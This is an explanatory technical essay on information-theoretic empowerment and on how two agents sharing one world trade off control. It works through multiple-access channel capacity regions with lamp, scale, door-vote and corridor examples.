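# Capacity regions and the tradeoff between agents' empowerment

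## Empowerment, channels and capacity regions

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent has over what it will later perceive. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as a person, a bacterium, a robot or a program. The mathematics comes from communication theory, with the agent's actions treated as the transmitted signal and its later sensor readings as the received one. The theory for a single agent is about twenty years old and fairly settled. Adding a second agent to the same world raises the question of whether more control for one must mean less for the other and, if so, whether the limit can be calculated.

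Engineers face a similar question when many phones transmit to one mast, because the phones cannot all send at full speed. Network information theory, which studies communication with more than one sender or receiver, describes this limit with a capacity region, the set of all combinations of transmission rates that the users can reach at the same time. If actions are signals, the capacity region of a shared world seems to show how one agent's control limits another's. How reliably it does so depends on what the rates mean for agents that are not trying to send messages.

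### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a random quantity R takes the value r with probability p(r), its entropy is H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random choice among four equally likely doors has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

A channel is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. For example, a lamp might have an "on" button, an "off" button, and wiring that reverses the command one time in ten. The channel consists only of the probabilities p(r|a) of each result r given each action a, so it doesn't depend on how often each button is pressed.

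The mutual information I(A;R) is the average number of bits an observer learns about the action by seeing the result. It equals H(R) − H(R|A), the uncertainty about the lamp before an observer learns which button the person pressed, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the person presses the two buttons equally often, the lamp is on half the time and H(R) is 1 bit. Because one press in ten is reversed, an observer who knows which button the person pressed is still uncertain about the lamp, and H(R|A) is 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.53 bits. If the wiring stays the same but the person presses "on" nine times in ten, the lamp is on 82 per cent of the time, H(R) drops to 0.68 bits, and the mutual information drops to 0.21 bits.

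Capacity does not depend on the agent's habits, because it is the largest mutual information over all input distributions p(a), C = max I(A;R). An even split is best for the lamp, so its capacity is 0.53 bits. Capacity also depends on the kind of fault, not just its frequency. If one press in ten produced an unmistakable error light instead of the wrong state, the capacity would rise to 0.9 bits, because the observer would know which presses failed. El Gamal and Kim (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory*, derive the capacity of such a channel as one minus the failure rate.

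### The empowerment of a single agent

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and a companion paper, *Empowerment*. They wanted a substitute for the utility functions that designers of adaptive systems write afresh for every task. They had noticed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all seem to matter because they open up options. Players of the board game Othello had a similar idea in "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Klyubin and colleagues measured options by channel capacity instead of counting actions, because channel capacity accounts for different actions having the same result and for one action having different results at different times.

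Their definition runs as follows. The agent chooses a sequence of n actions in advance and carries them out without consulting its sensors along the way. R is the sensor reading after the last of them. The n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the sequence to that reading:

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; R), over all distributions of the action sequence.

An agent with a hundred actions has zero empowerment if it observes the same result whichever one it takes. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) still starts from the original definition, though some variants let later actions depend on what the agent observes along the way. The reasons for studying empowerment have changed more than the formula. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies it as one candidate for measuring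 how much power people keep as AI agents enter social and technical systems.

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has one certain result, so H(R|A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(R). *Empowerment*, a survey of the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), shows that this entropy is largest when all reachable results are equally likely, and that it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. On an infinite square grid, an agent that senses its position and can stay put or step to any of the four neighbouring cells can reach 5 cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which gives 13 cells and 3.70 bits for two steps.

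If the cell has walls on three sides, the agent still has five actions, but four of them leave it where it is. It can reach only two cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues computed one-step empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze and found that it ranged from this value to the 2.32 bits of a cell with no walls.

The dead end also shows what the maximisation does. If an agent chose evenly among its five actions, it would leave the cell one time in five, and the mutual information would be 0.72 bits. To reach the full bit, half the probability has to go to the one action that leads out. This distribution is used to score the state, not to predict what the agent will do there. Klyubin and colleagues correctly described it as the one an agent should follow to put the most information into its sensor, but an agent rarely has that aim. The survey by Salge and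 colleagues distinguishes the distribution that achieves the capacity from the one that governs an empowerment-driven agent. Such an agent computes the score of each state it could move to and heads for a high one, so it would walk out of the dead end. The same distinction holds in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), where an agent rebuilds a world of blocks to raise its own score. It also holds in the setting of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, where a robot computes a human's empowerment, and the maximising distribution is again used to score the state rather than to predict the human's behaviour.

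Control adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can perceive its effects. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, a neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never senses the effect, directly or indirectly. On the open grid, five-step empowerment far from any box is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. Near a box that the agent can push, it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. If the sensor does not report the box, the value is 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that cannot be moved blocks some paths and lowers the value slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst. A second agent could likewise raise empowerment by being something to influence, or lower it by being in the way, and what each agent's sensor reports will matter too.

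### What a coding theorem guarantees

Claude Shannon's channel coding theorem of 1948 explains what a fractional figure such as 0.53 bits means for a noisy channel by considering many uses of the channel. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a code, which assigns each possible message a sequence of n inputs, called its codeword. The rate of the code is the number of bits in a message divided by n, so a code of rate 0.5 over 10,000 button presses distinguishes 2^5,000 messages. A rate is achievable if there are codes of that rate whose probability of error shrinks to zero as n grows. Shannon proved that every rate below max I(A;R) is achievable and no rate above it is.

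The proof, as El Gamal and Kim present it, picks the codewords at random. The receiver then looks for the one codeword that has the expected statistical relation to the output. For the lamp, that is a codeword that disagrees with the lamp's record in about a tenth of the places. Decoding can fail in two ways. First, the true codeword may fail the test because the wiring reversed an unusual number of presses, but the law of large numbers makes this rare over long blocks. Second, a wrong codeword may pass by chance. Each wrong codeword has a chance of roughly 2^(−n·I(A;R)) of passing, and there are about 2^(n·rate) of them. The expected number of false matches is therefore about 2^(−n·(I(A;R) − rate)), which goes to zero as n grows if the rate is below I(A;R).

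The guarantee of reliable messages therefore requires long blocks, a codebook shared by both ends, and a channel that behaves the same way at every use. Agents seldom meet these conditions. For example, once an agent steps out of a dead end, its next action goes through a different channel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that capacity, in practical terms, describes coding over repeated uses, and add that in deterministic worlds it reduces to a count of the outcomes the agent can produce without error. The 2.32 bits of the open grid cell therefore literally mean that the agent can pick any of five cells and be certain of reaching it.

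The lamp's 0.53 bits are an average reduction in uncertainty and are not available in any single press. That average may be enough to rank one state above another. It less clearly supports the claim that two agents can have certain amounts of control at the same time, because in information theory "at the same time" means that a receiver can decode both agents' messages.

### Two senders and one result

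*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) remarks that the single-agent definition of empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents. The probabilities p(r|a) for agent A depend on what agent B does, so until we specify B's behaviour, A has no channel whose capacity we could compute.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), got around this by treating the two agents as two senders on one channel. The agents' actions reach their sensors only through the next state of the environment. A sensor can lose information about that state but cannot add any, so neither agent can sense more about the actions than the state contains. They therefore let both agents see the full state R and considered a single step from a fixed starting point. The result is a rule p(r|a,b) with two inputs and one output,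 which information theorists call a multiple-access channel, the same kind of channel as in the example of the phones and the mast.

With two senders, there is a pair of rates (x, y) instead of a single number to maximise, where A sends x bits per use of the channel and B sends y. The senders have independent messages and separate codes. The receiver sees only R and must recover both messages. El Gamal and Kim define a pair as achievable if there are codes for which the probability of decoding either message wrongly goes to zero as the blocks grow longer. The capacity region is the set of all achievable pairs, together with its boundary.

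Rudolf Ahlswede, in a paper from 1971, and Henry Liao, in a dissertation of 1972, found the formula for this region, which Leditzky, Alhejji and colleagues (2020), in *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels*, state compactly. Choose a distribution for A's action and, independently, one for B's. Then the senders can reach every pair that satisfies

- x ≤ I(A;R|B)
- y ≤ I(B;R|A)
- x + y ≤ I(A,B;R)

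where I(A;R|B) is the mutual information between A's action and the result for someone who already knows B's action, and I(A,B;R) is the information that the result carries about the two actions together. The full region comes from collecting the pairs for every independent choice of the two distributions and then taking the convex hull, that is, adding every point on a straight line between two pairs in the collection.

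The first inequality holds because A cannot send more information than a receiver who already knows B's action could learn about A's action. The second is the same bound for B. The third holds because the agents share one output, which can carry only a limited number of bits from both of them combined. The inputs must be independent because the two senders have separate messages and cannot communicate with each other. Agents that can correlate their actions face a different limit.

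For one choice of distributions, the three inequalities usually define a pentagon, a rectangle with one corner cut off at 45 degrees. Along the cut edge, B loses one bit for every bit A gains. If I(A,B;R) equals the sum of the two conditional terms, the region is a full rectangle, and with those distributions each agent can have its maximum whatever the other has. Whether agents in a shared world must trade control therefore depends on the channel p(r|a,b).

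At one end of the sliced edge, B gets its full I(B;R|A). Since the total splits as I(A,B;R) = I(A;R) + I(B;R|A), this leaves I(A;R) for A. A receiver reaches this point by first decoding A's message while treating B's signal as noise, then using A's decoded codeword to decode B's message. Decoding in the opposite order gives the other end.

Agents can achieve the points between achievable pairs by time-sharing. They use one pair of codes for an agreed fraction of the block and another pair for the rest, and their rates are the weighted averages. If the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are achievable, then taking turns for equal periods gives (½, ½), and giving A three quarters of the time gives (¾, ¼). This is why the formula includes a convex hull. Time-sharing assumes that the agents have a common clock and a schedule, and El Gamal and Kim note that without synchronisation the region may fail to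 be convex. Phones on a network have a clock and a protocol, but two animals, or two robots from different makers, may have neither, and then they cannot achieve some of the points in the textbook region.

Unlike a multiple-access channel, an interference channel has a separate receiver for each sender. Each agent therefore has its own sensor, and the other agent's actions disturb what it reads. No general formula for the interference channel's capacity region was known when El Gamal and Kim wrote in 2010, although they list the multiple-access channel as solved.

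### Conditional and unconditional influence

The formula contains two measures of how much A affects the result. A's unconditional influence, I(A;R), is how much someone who doesn't know B's action can learn about the result from A's action. A's conditional influence, I(A;R|B), is the same quantity for someone who does know B's action. When the agents act independently, the conditional influence is at least as large as the unconditional influence, because knowing B's action can only help to trace the result back to A. For example, if A and B each have a switch that toggles the same lamp, and B flips its switch with probability 1/2, A's unconditional influence is zero but its conditional influence can be one bit.

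Both agents can have a large conditional influence at once under the same pair of habits. They compete only because of the third inequality, which requires a single result to reveal both actions to a receiver that knew neither.

Capdepuy and colleagues point out a difficulty with the conditional terms. An agent cannot know what another agent is doing at the same moment unless both draw on a common source of information. In the communication setting, the receiver isn't given B's signal either, but it can decode the signal because it has B's codebook. An agent that only shares an environment with B has no codebook, so the unconditional figure may be more realistic for it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the unconditional approach. Before they compute the human's empowerment, they average the robot's action out of the environment according to the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

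By this measure, A's influence depends partly on B's behaviour. If B always does the same thing in a given state, A has no uncertainty about B, and A's two figures are equal. A fully predictable B also sends no information, so its rate is zero, which leaves more room for A's rate in the capacity region. B's empowerment may still be as high as before, because empowerment measures what B could do, whether or not B ever does it. A capacity region limits the rates that both agents can use together, but two empowerment values, each computed with the other agent's behaviour held fixed, may not be achievable together.

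## Two agents acting on one shared world

The multiple-access channel simplifies a fuller model in which each agent acts in a loop. The state of the world affects the agent's sensor reading, the reading informs its next action, and the action helps produce the next state. When two agents share a world, both loops run through the same state, which Capdepuy and colleagues call a "choke point". The actions of a robot's two arms also affect the same state, so the model also covers one agent with two actuators.

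### What the model leaves out

The rule p(r|a,b) simplifies the two loops in several ways, and each simplification removes something that real agents have to deal with.

Assuming that both agents see the full state R gives an upper limit on their empowerment with real sensors, but it ignores differences in what they can see. Suppose two people each control one lamp but can see only the other's. The state records both actions perfectly, but neither person sees any effect of their own action, so both have zero empowerment, whereas the full-state model would assign each of them 1 bit.

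They study a single step. Over several steps, each agent would see the last result before acting again, which engineers call feedback. *A New Achievable Rate Region for the Discrete Memoryless Multiple-Access Channel* (2009) cites Gaarder and Wolf's result that feedback enlarges the capacity region of the adder channel, described below. *New Bounds for the Capacity Region of the Finite-State Multiple Access Channel* (2008) proves that feedback does not enlarge the region for the XOR channel, also described below. A multi-step version of the model would need directed information, a form of mutual information between two sequences that counts only influence running forward in time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues base their measure on it because the human in their model observes the state while acting.

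The world also starts in one fixed, known state, so the model doesn't need to include how much each agent knows about its circumstances. Such knowledge would otherwise matter, since someone who doesn't know whether a lamp is on can't predict what flicking its switch will do.

The environment has no memory, so the result depends only on the two actions, and nothing the agents do now affects what they can do later. This removes much of what they might compete over. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010), the doctoral thesis in which the model first appeared, adds some memory. In one example, the world has two states. A's actions largely decide what happens next in one state, and B's do in the other. Both agents see the state, and each picks the policy that gives it the most empowerment. Capdepuy searched for Nash equilibria, pairs of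 policies from which neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy, and found one. It gave each agent about 0.06 bits of empowerment, although other policies would have given both about 0.15.

The transition probabilities show why. In A's favourable state, B has one action that lets A set the next state with 80 per cent reliability and another that lowers this to 70 per cent. A keeps trying to stay in that state, and B chooses the second action because it makes the system more likely to move to B's own favourable state. The roles reverse once the system is there, and a model without memory cannot capture the resulting loss.

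Finally, Capdepuy and colleagues represent everything the agents share from their past, such as a clock both can see, as one variable, C, the common information. Any correlation between the agents' actions has to come from C. The model leaves out how the agents set C up, although in a real environment they would have to use some of their actions to signal to each other. The restriction to two agents is the least limiting of the simplifications. According to *The Road to Next-Generation Multiple Access* (2024), Ahlswede's 1971 result already covered three senders.

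### Four small channels

In each of the following channels, A and B each choose 0 or 1, and the result R depends on both choices. Unless stated otherwise, the figures are for agents that choose 0 and 1 with equal probability, independently of each other.

With separate bits, A and B each have a switch for their own lamp. R consists of the states of both lamps, so it has four equally likely values and an entropy of 2 bits. An observer can read A's action from A's lamp whether or not they know what B did, so I(A;R) and I(A;R|B) are both 1 bit. The capacity region is a square with sides of 1 bit. The limit on the sum, x + y ≤ 2, adds no restriction beyond the individual limits, so each agent can reach 1 bit without reducing the other's capacity. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Examples of MACs. Maximal Pe and zero-error capacity*, a set of lecture notes, derives the same result for noisy separate channels,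 where the region is a rectangle whose sides are the two capacities. If the wiring of A's lamp reversed one command in ten, A's side would shrink to 0.53 bits and B's would stay at 1.

The XOR channel works like a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, one for agent A and one for agent B. The lamp starts off and ends up on if exactly one of them flicks a switch. Anyone who knows what B did can work out A's action from the lamp, so A's conditional influence is 1 bit, and so is B's. But the lamp has only two states, so it can carry at most 1 bit about the two actions together. The region is therefore the triangle x + y ≤ 1, and along its edge one agent loses a bit for each bit the other gains. Faults in the wiring shrink the total but leave this one-for-one exchange unchanged. If the lamp ended in the wrong state one time in ten, A and B would have 0.53 bits to divide between them.

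For the adder channel, imagine a scale on which A and B can each place an identical weight. It reads 0, 1 or 2. A reading of 0 or 2 reveals both actions, but a reading of 1 leaves open who placed the weight. Capdepuy and colleagues call this the binary erasure channel, because the middle reading works like an error symbol. The three readings have probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so

H(R) = ¼·2 + ½·1 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits.

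The actions fully determine the reading, so this is also I(A,B;R). An observer who knows B's action can work out A's from the reading, so A's conditional influence is 1 bit. Without knowing B's action, the observer can identify A's only when the reading is 0 or 2, which happens half the time, so A's unconditional influence is 0.5 bits. The region is a pentagon with its outer corners at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

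The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain how two senders could reach the corner where B has the full bit. B chooses freely at every step, so for A the scale behaves like a channel that loses half its symbols. A can get half a bit per step through it with an ordinary error-correcting code. The receiver decodes A's entire sequence and subtracts it from the readings, which leaves all of B's actions. B gets its full bit only because A limits itself to sequences from a codebook that the receiver knows. *Spatially Coupled Codes over the Multiple Access Channel* (2011) covers the case where the scale gives no reading a fraction ε of the time. This multiplies every figure by 1 − ε, so the pentagon shrinks but keeps its shape.

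With the adder, capacity also loses the simple meaning it had for one agent in a deterministic world, where it counted the outcomes the agent could bring about with certainty. The scale is deterministic, but if A and B both keep two options open, half the time the reading doesn't show who did what. In a single step, only one of them can have a choice that the reading is certain to show.

The last channel is a vote on whether to open a door. If A and B agree, the door does what they voted for. Otherwise, a coin flip decides. Capdepuy and colleagues call such a channel "totalistic" because only the sum of the two inputs matters. Suppose A and B vote independently, each voting to open half the time. The door is then open half the time, so H(R) is 1 bit. The coin decides half the time, which leaves half a bit of uncertainty even for someone who knows both votes, so I(A,B;R) is 0.5 bits. If A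 votes to open, the door opens with probability ¾. The entropy of a ¾–¼ split is 0.81 bits, so A's unconditional influence is 0.19 bits. The remaining 0.31 bits are B's conditional influence, and by symmetry A's is the same. These voting probabilities give a pentagon with corners at (0.31, 0.19) and (0.19, 0.31). The full region is slightly larger, since A can reach 0.32 bits if B always votes the same way and A votes against B two times in five.

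| Channel | A's influence, B's action unknown | A's influence, B's action known | Information about both actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bits | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adder | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Totalistic | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

For independent actions, the gap between A's two figures equals I(A;B|R), the information that one action gives about the other once the result is known. Capdepuy's thesis calls this gap synergy. In the staircase example it is one bit, because B's action and the lamp's state together determine A's action, while either alone gives no information about it.

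### How the authors classify interference

Capdepuy and colleagues sort channels by what coordination can add. They compare the uncoordinated capacity, which is the largest I(A,B;R) that agents can reach when they act independently, with the coordinated capacity, which is the largest they can reach when their actions may be correlated. They also check whether common information lets the agents reach pairs of individual rates that they could not reach without it.

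In a non-interfering channel, such as the two lamps, the capacities are equal and common information adds no new pairs. In a weakly interfering channel, such as XOR, the capacities are still equal, but common information adds new pairs. In a strongly interfering channel, common information adds new pairs and the capacities differ. The vote on the door is strongly interfering because two agents that always vote alike never leave the decision to the coin.

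The labels "weakly interfering" and "strongly interfering" describe how much agents stand to gain from coordination, not how much they get in each other's way. XOR counts as weakly interfering, yet it is the only one of the four channels on which B can reduce A's unconditional influence to zero by acting at random. The adder doesn't fit neatly into either class. Capdepuy's thesis lists it as strongly interfering because its coordinated capacity is slightly higher than its uncoordinated one, but in the thesis's numerical search, common information gave the individual agents no new rate pairs.

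### Two capacity regions

The region used so far is what the 2012 paper calls the absolute region. It assesses A's influence for someone who knows B's action. Since A has no such knowledge at the moment of acting, Capdepuy and colleagues define a second one, the common region, which conditions only on what both agents know:

- x ≤ I(A;R|C)
- y ≤ I(B;R|C)
- x + y ≤ I(A,B;R|C)

Conditioning on C also means that neither agent gets credit for information that came from C. If both people flick their switches at times set by a clock, an observer who can see the clock learns nothing from the lamp about either person's own choices.

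The third line never excludes anything here, although it resembles the limit that cut the corner off the pentagon. Once C is known, the agents act independently, and for independent actions the two unconditional influences never add up to more than the information about both actions together. So for any fixed pair of policies, the common region is a rectangle, and both agents can have their full unconditional influence at once.

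The agents still limit each other, but through their behaviour: the more freely B acts, the noisier A's channel becomes. In the absolute region, the agents can keep the same action distributions and divide what a single receiver can decode, whereas in the common region there is no joint decoding, and A can gain only if B becomes more predictable.

### The staircase lamp as a test

XOR is a good place to test whether these rates measure control, because the candidate figures lie so far apart. Let A flick its switch with probability p and B with probability q, independently of each other. The lamp ends up on with probability s = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Write h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For someone who knows A's action, the only uncertainty left about the lamp is whether B flicked, which is h(q). Therefore

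I(A;R) = h(s) − h(q) and I(B;R) = h(s) − h(p).

If both agents choose evenly, s is ½, and each agent has an unconditional influence of 1 − 1 = 0 bits and a conditional influence of 1 bit. An observer who watches only A and the lamp would conclude that A's switch is disconnected, but would find that it works every time if they could also see B.

Now let both agents have the same bias, so that p = q. Each has an unconditional influence of h(2p(1 − p)) − h(p):

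- at p = 0.05, 0.453 − 0.286 = 0.17 bits
- at p = 0.12, 0.744 − 0.529 = 0.21 bits
- at p = 0.30, 0.981 − 0.881 = 0.10 bits
- at p = 0.50, 1 − 1 = 0 bits

An agent conveys little if it rarely flicks its switch, but flicking it often masks the other agent's signal. The best compromise is for both agents to flick their switches about 12 per cent of the time (or, equally, 88 per cent), which gives each about 0.21 bits.

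Taking turns does much better. Suppose C is a fair coin that both agents can see. On heads, A chooses evenly between flicking its switch and leaving it alone, while B leaves its own alone. On tails, they swap roles. Each agent has 1 bit of influence half the time and none the other half, so I(A;R|C) and I(B;R|C) are both 0.5 bits, which is the midpoint of the triangle's edge. This requires very little correlation between the actions, since it only rules out both agents flicking on the same turn. Capdepuy puts the mutual information between their actions at about 0.12 bits.

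A theorem in the notes by El Gamal and Kim explains why taking turns helps. Suppose each agent chooses a distribution over whole sequences of k actions, still independently of the other. The unconditional influence per step, (1/k)·I(A₁…A_k; R₁…R_k), can then exceed its single-step value, and over all block lengths the pairs of such influences fill the same capacity region as the single-step formula with its conditional terms. An equal split on the staircase needs only two steps, with A using the first and B the second. Neither agent has to learn what the other did, but both have to know when the other will keep still. The corners of the adder's pentagon require much longer blocks and a code more complex than taking turns.

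How much an agreement helps therefore depends on the channel. The following table shows how many bits per step each of two agents gets when they share equally. In the first column, they act at the same time without knowing each other's actions, using the best probabilities for that case.

| Channel | Acting at once | Taking turns | Equal point on the edge of the capacity region |
|---|---|---|---|
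| Separate bits | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| XOR | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adder | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Totalistic | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The 0.52 bits on the adder come from A placing its weight about seven times in ten and B about three times in ten. On the door vote, taking turns is slightly worse than voting at the same time. In both cases the capacity region includes an equal split that neither method reaches, because achieving it requires a receiver with both agents' codebooks.

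Even the one-for-one tradeoff on XOR depends on what the receiver needs to recover. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes describe a receiver that needs only the XOR of the two senders' messages. With suitable codes, both senders can use the full rate at once, which is twice what each would get from an equal split. Two people who care whether the stairs are lit, not who lit them, are closer to this case than to the one the capacity region describes.

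### Which figure is the empowerment?

If A never observes B's action, that action is part of the noise in A's channel, and A's empowerment is the maximum of h(s) − h(q) over p, with B's habits held fixed. If A chooses evenly, s is ½ whatever B does, so the maximum is 1 − h(q). A has zero empowerment if B flicks the switch with probability ½, and 1 bit if B never touches it. If B flicks it 12 per cent of the time, A has 0.47 bits. This is more than double the 0.21 above because empowerment is calculated using A's best distribution, while B's is unchanged.

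The conditional figure is also an empowerment, but for an agent with a better sensor. If A can see B's switch as well as the lamp, its sensor reading is the pair (R, B), and I(A;R,B) equals I(A;R|B) when the actions are independent. B's action can be treated as part of the state of the world, so single-agent theory has names for both cases. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes general empowerment, which averages over the unknown state of the world, from context-dependent empowerment, which takes account of the states an agent can tell apart.

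The conditional figure is 1 bit whether A sees B's switch before acting or only afterwards, but A has control in the ordinary sense only in the first case. If A sees the switch before acting, it can decide whether the stairs will be lit. If A sees it only afterwards, it can tell that its own flick made a difference, but it could not choose the outcome. This seems a good reason to use the conditional figure only for agents that can observe each other in time to respond, and the unconditional one otherwise.

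The remaining figure, the half bit from taking turns, is each agent's average. At each turn one agent has 1 bit of empowerment and the other has none. The average holds only as long as both agents keep taking turns.

With the unconditional definition, the capacity region does not bound the two agents' empowerments. Suppose both people habitually leave the staircase switches alone. Then h(p) and h(q) are zero and each person has 1 bit of empowerment, so the pair is (1, 1), which lies outside the triangle x + y ≤ 1. Both values are correct because either person could set the lamp as they liked, provided the other kept doing nothing. If both started to choose evenly, each would have zero empowerment.

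## Two agents in a corridor: what coordination is worth

In the staircase lamp example, both agents control a single object. Capdepuy and colleagues also applied their model to agents that have positions and can get in each other's way. Agent A stands to the left of agent B on a line of tiles, and both act once, at the same time. Each can step left or right, and in some versions can also stay still. Both agents then see both positions.

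The agents can't share a tile. An agent that steps towards an occupied tile doesn't move if the other agent stays put or steps towards it. If the other agent leaves the tile, the step succeeds, so two neighbours can move in the same direction together. If both try to step onto the same empty tile, one of them gets it by a fair coin flip and the other stays where it was.

Capdepuy and colleagues tried three starting positions: the agents touching, one empty tile apart, and two apart. For each, they computed the uncoordinated capacity, where the agents' actions are independent, and the coordinated capacity, where they may be correlated.

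| Start | Actions per agent | Uncoordinated capacity (bits) | Coordinated capacity (bits) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 | 2 | 2 | Non-interfering |
| One tile apart | 2 | 2 | 2 | Non-interfering |
| Two tiles apart | 2 | 2 | 2 | Non-interfering |
| Touching | 3 | 2.5 | 2.58 | Strongly interfering |
| One tile apart | 3 | 2.92 | 3 | Strongly interfering |
| Two tiles apart | 3 | 3.17 | 3.17 | Non-interfering |

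Agents that start two tiles apart can't meet in one step, so the result always shows what each did. The capacity is then the logarithm of the number of action pairs, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits with two actions each and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits with three.

### Nine action pairs, six outcomes

When the agents touch and have three actions each, the nine action pairs lead to only six outcomes:

| | B steps left | B stays | B steps right |
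|---|---|---|---|
| A steps left | Both shift left | Only A moves | Both move apart |
| A stays | No change | No change | Only B moves |
| A steps right | No change | No change | Both shift right |

The result always shows whether A stepped away from B and whether B stepped away from A. If exactly one of them did, it also shows which of the two remaining actions the other agent took. If neither did, the corridor looks the same for all four action pairs.

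Suppose A steps away with probability a and B with probability b, independently, and each splits the remaining probability evenly between its other two actions. The total information is then

I(A,B;R) = h(a) + h(b) + a(1 − b) + b(1 − a),

where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. The last two terms are the probability that exactly one agent steps away, which is when the result gives the extra bit. The total is largest when both agents step away half the time and take each of their other actions a quarter of the time. It is then 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 bits. "No change" and "both move apart" each have probability ¼, and the other four outcomes have probability ⅛ each.

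Agents that can correlate their actions can do slightly better by making all six outcomes equally likely, which gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Two thirds of the time, instead of half, exactly one agent then steps away.

With one empty tile between the agents, they conflict only when both step inwards. The result of the coin toss is then the same as if one agent had stepped inwards and the other had stayed. Coordinated agents can avoid this conflict and use the other eight pairs of actions equally often, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Independent agents can rule it out only if one of them never steps inwards. They do better if each steps inwards about a quarter of the time and they accept an occasional conflict, which gives 2.92 bits.

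### Why some collisions don't count as interference

Touching agents that have only two actions can still collide, yet the table lists them as non-interfering. Capdepuy and colleagues address this in a footnote. If both agents step inwards, neither moves, and no other pair of actions has that result, so the collision identifies both actions as clearly as free movement would. When one tile separates the agents, the coin adds some randomness, but neither of its two results can arise from any other pair of actions. In both cases, each agent has a full bit of influence whatever the other does.

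B can still stop A from getting what it wants. If A wants to be one tile further right, it gets there only if B moves right too. A's choice always makes a visible difference, but B's choice determines which results are open to A. Empowerment depends on how many results A can bring about and tell apart, not on which results they are. Two "non-interfering" agents with goals could therefore still get in each other's way.

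The "stay" action makes an unchanged corridor ambiguous, so the agents now interfere in the technical sense too. Their total still rises from 2 bits to 2.5 because they have more options.

The formula for the total also shows how touching agents limit each other. A's share is h(a) + b(1 − a), and B's is h(b) + a(1 − b). Each share is the same whether or not an observer knows the other agent's action, because the two agents' actions remain independent when the corridor is unchanged. So for any fixed a and b, the rate region is a rectangle, and neither agent needs the other's codebook to get its full share. When the uncoordinated total is at its maximum, each agent's share is 1.25 bits.

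The tradeoff comes from the agents' habits, because A's empowerment depends on how readily B makes room. If B always steps away, A's three actions all have distinct results and A's empowerment can reach log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, but B is then fully predictable and sends nothing. If B never steps away, A's maximum falls to 1 bit. As on the staircase, the two empowerments can add up to more than the agents could use together. If both habitually step away, each has an empowerment of 1.58 bits, but even coordinated agents can't send more than 2.58 bits in total.

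### A survey of small channels

To see how much coordination can add in general, Capdepuy and colleagues surveyed channels in which each agent has two actions and the result has four possible values. They allowed only probabilities that are multiples of ¼. This leaves 35 possible distributions of the result for each of the four action pairs, which gives 35⁴ = 1,500,625 channels.

For each channel they computed the uncoordinated capacity with Rezaeian and Grant's 2004 algorithm. The coordinated capacity is easier to compute, because two agents that can correlate their actions freely are equivalent to one sender with four actions. They also measured how much coordination this capacity required, using the mutual information I(A;B) between the two actions.

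They expected the gain in capacity to be no larger than the amount of coordination, and this held in most channels. In a few, the gain was slightly larger, and they couldn't explain why. They also noticed that coordination never more than doubled the capacity.

### Gaining more than the coordination costs

One of the exceptions is the adder, the scale on which each agent may place a weight. Its uncoordinated capacity is 1.5 bits. Coordinated agents can make the three readings equally likely by choosing the same action two thirds of the time, which raises the capacity to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The gain of 0.085 bits is slightly more than the 0.082 bits of coordination it takes. Capdepuy and colleagues suggested that the agents might somehow be using the shared information twice.

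Simple arithmetic explains the result without that idea. The information in the reading equals the entropy of the two actions minus the uncertainty about them that remains after the reading. Independent agents have 2 bits of entropy, and half a bit of uncertainty remains because half the readings are 1, which leaves 1.5 bits of information. Correlating the actions lowers their entropy by 0.082 bits, to 1.918. But only a third of the readings are now 1, so the remaining uncertainty falls by 0.167 bits, to 0.333. The information therefore rises by 0.085 bits. This net gain does not have to be smaller than the entropy lost.

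Touching agents with three actions gain as much from coordination as agents on the adder do, because their uncoordinated and coordinated capacities are each exactly one bit higher than the adder's. To reach the coordinated capacity, they need to act so that two thirds of the time exactly one of them steps away. This takes as much coordination as matching two thirds of the time on the adder.

Weaker coordination on the adder gives a much better return:

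| How often the actions match | Coordination (bits) | Gain (bits) | Gain per bit of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 | 0.0097 | 34 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | 0.043 | 5.9 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.071 | 2.4 |
| 66.7% | 0.082 | 0.085 | 1.04 |

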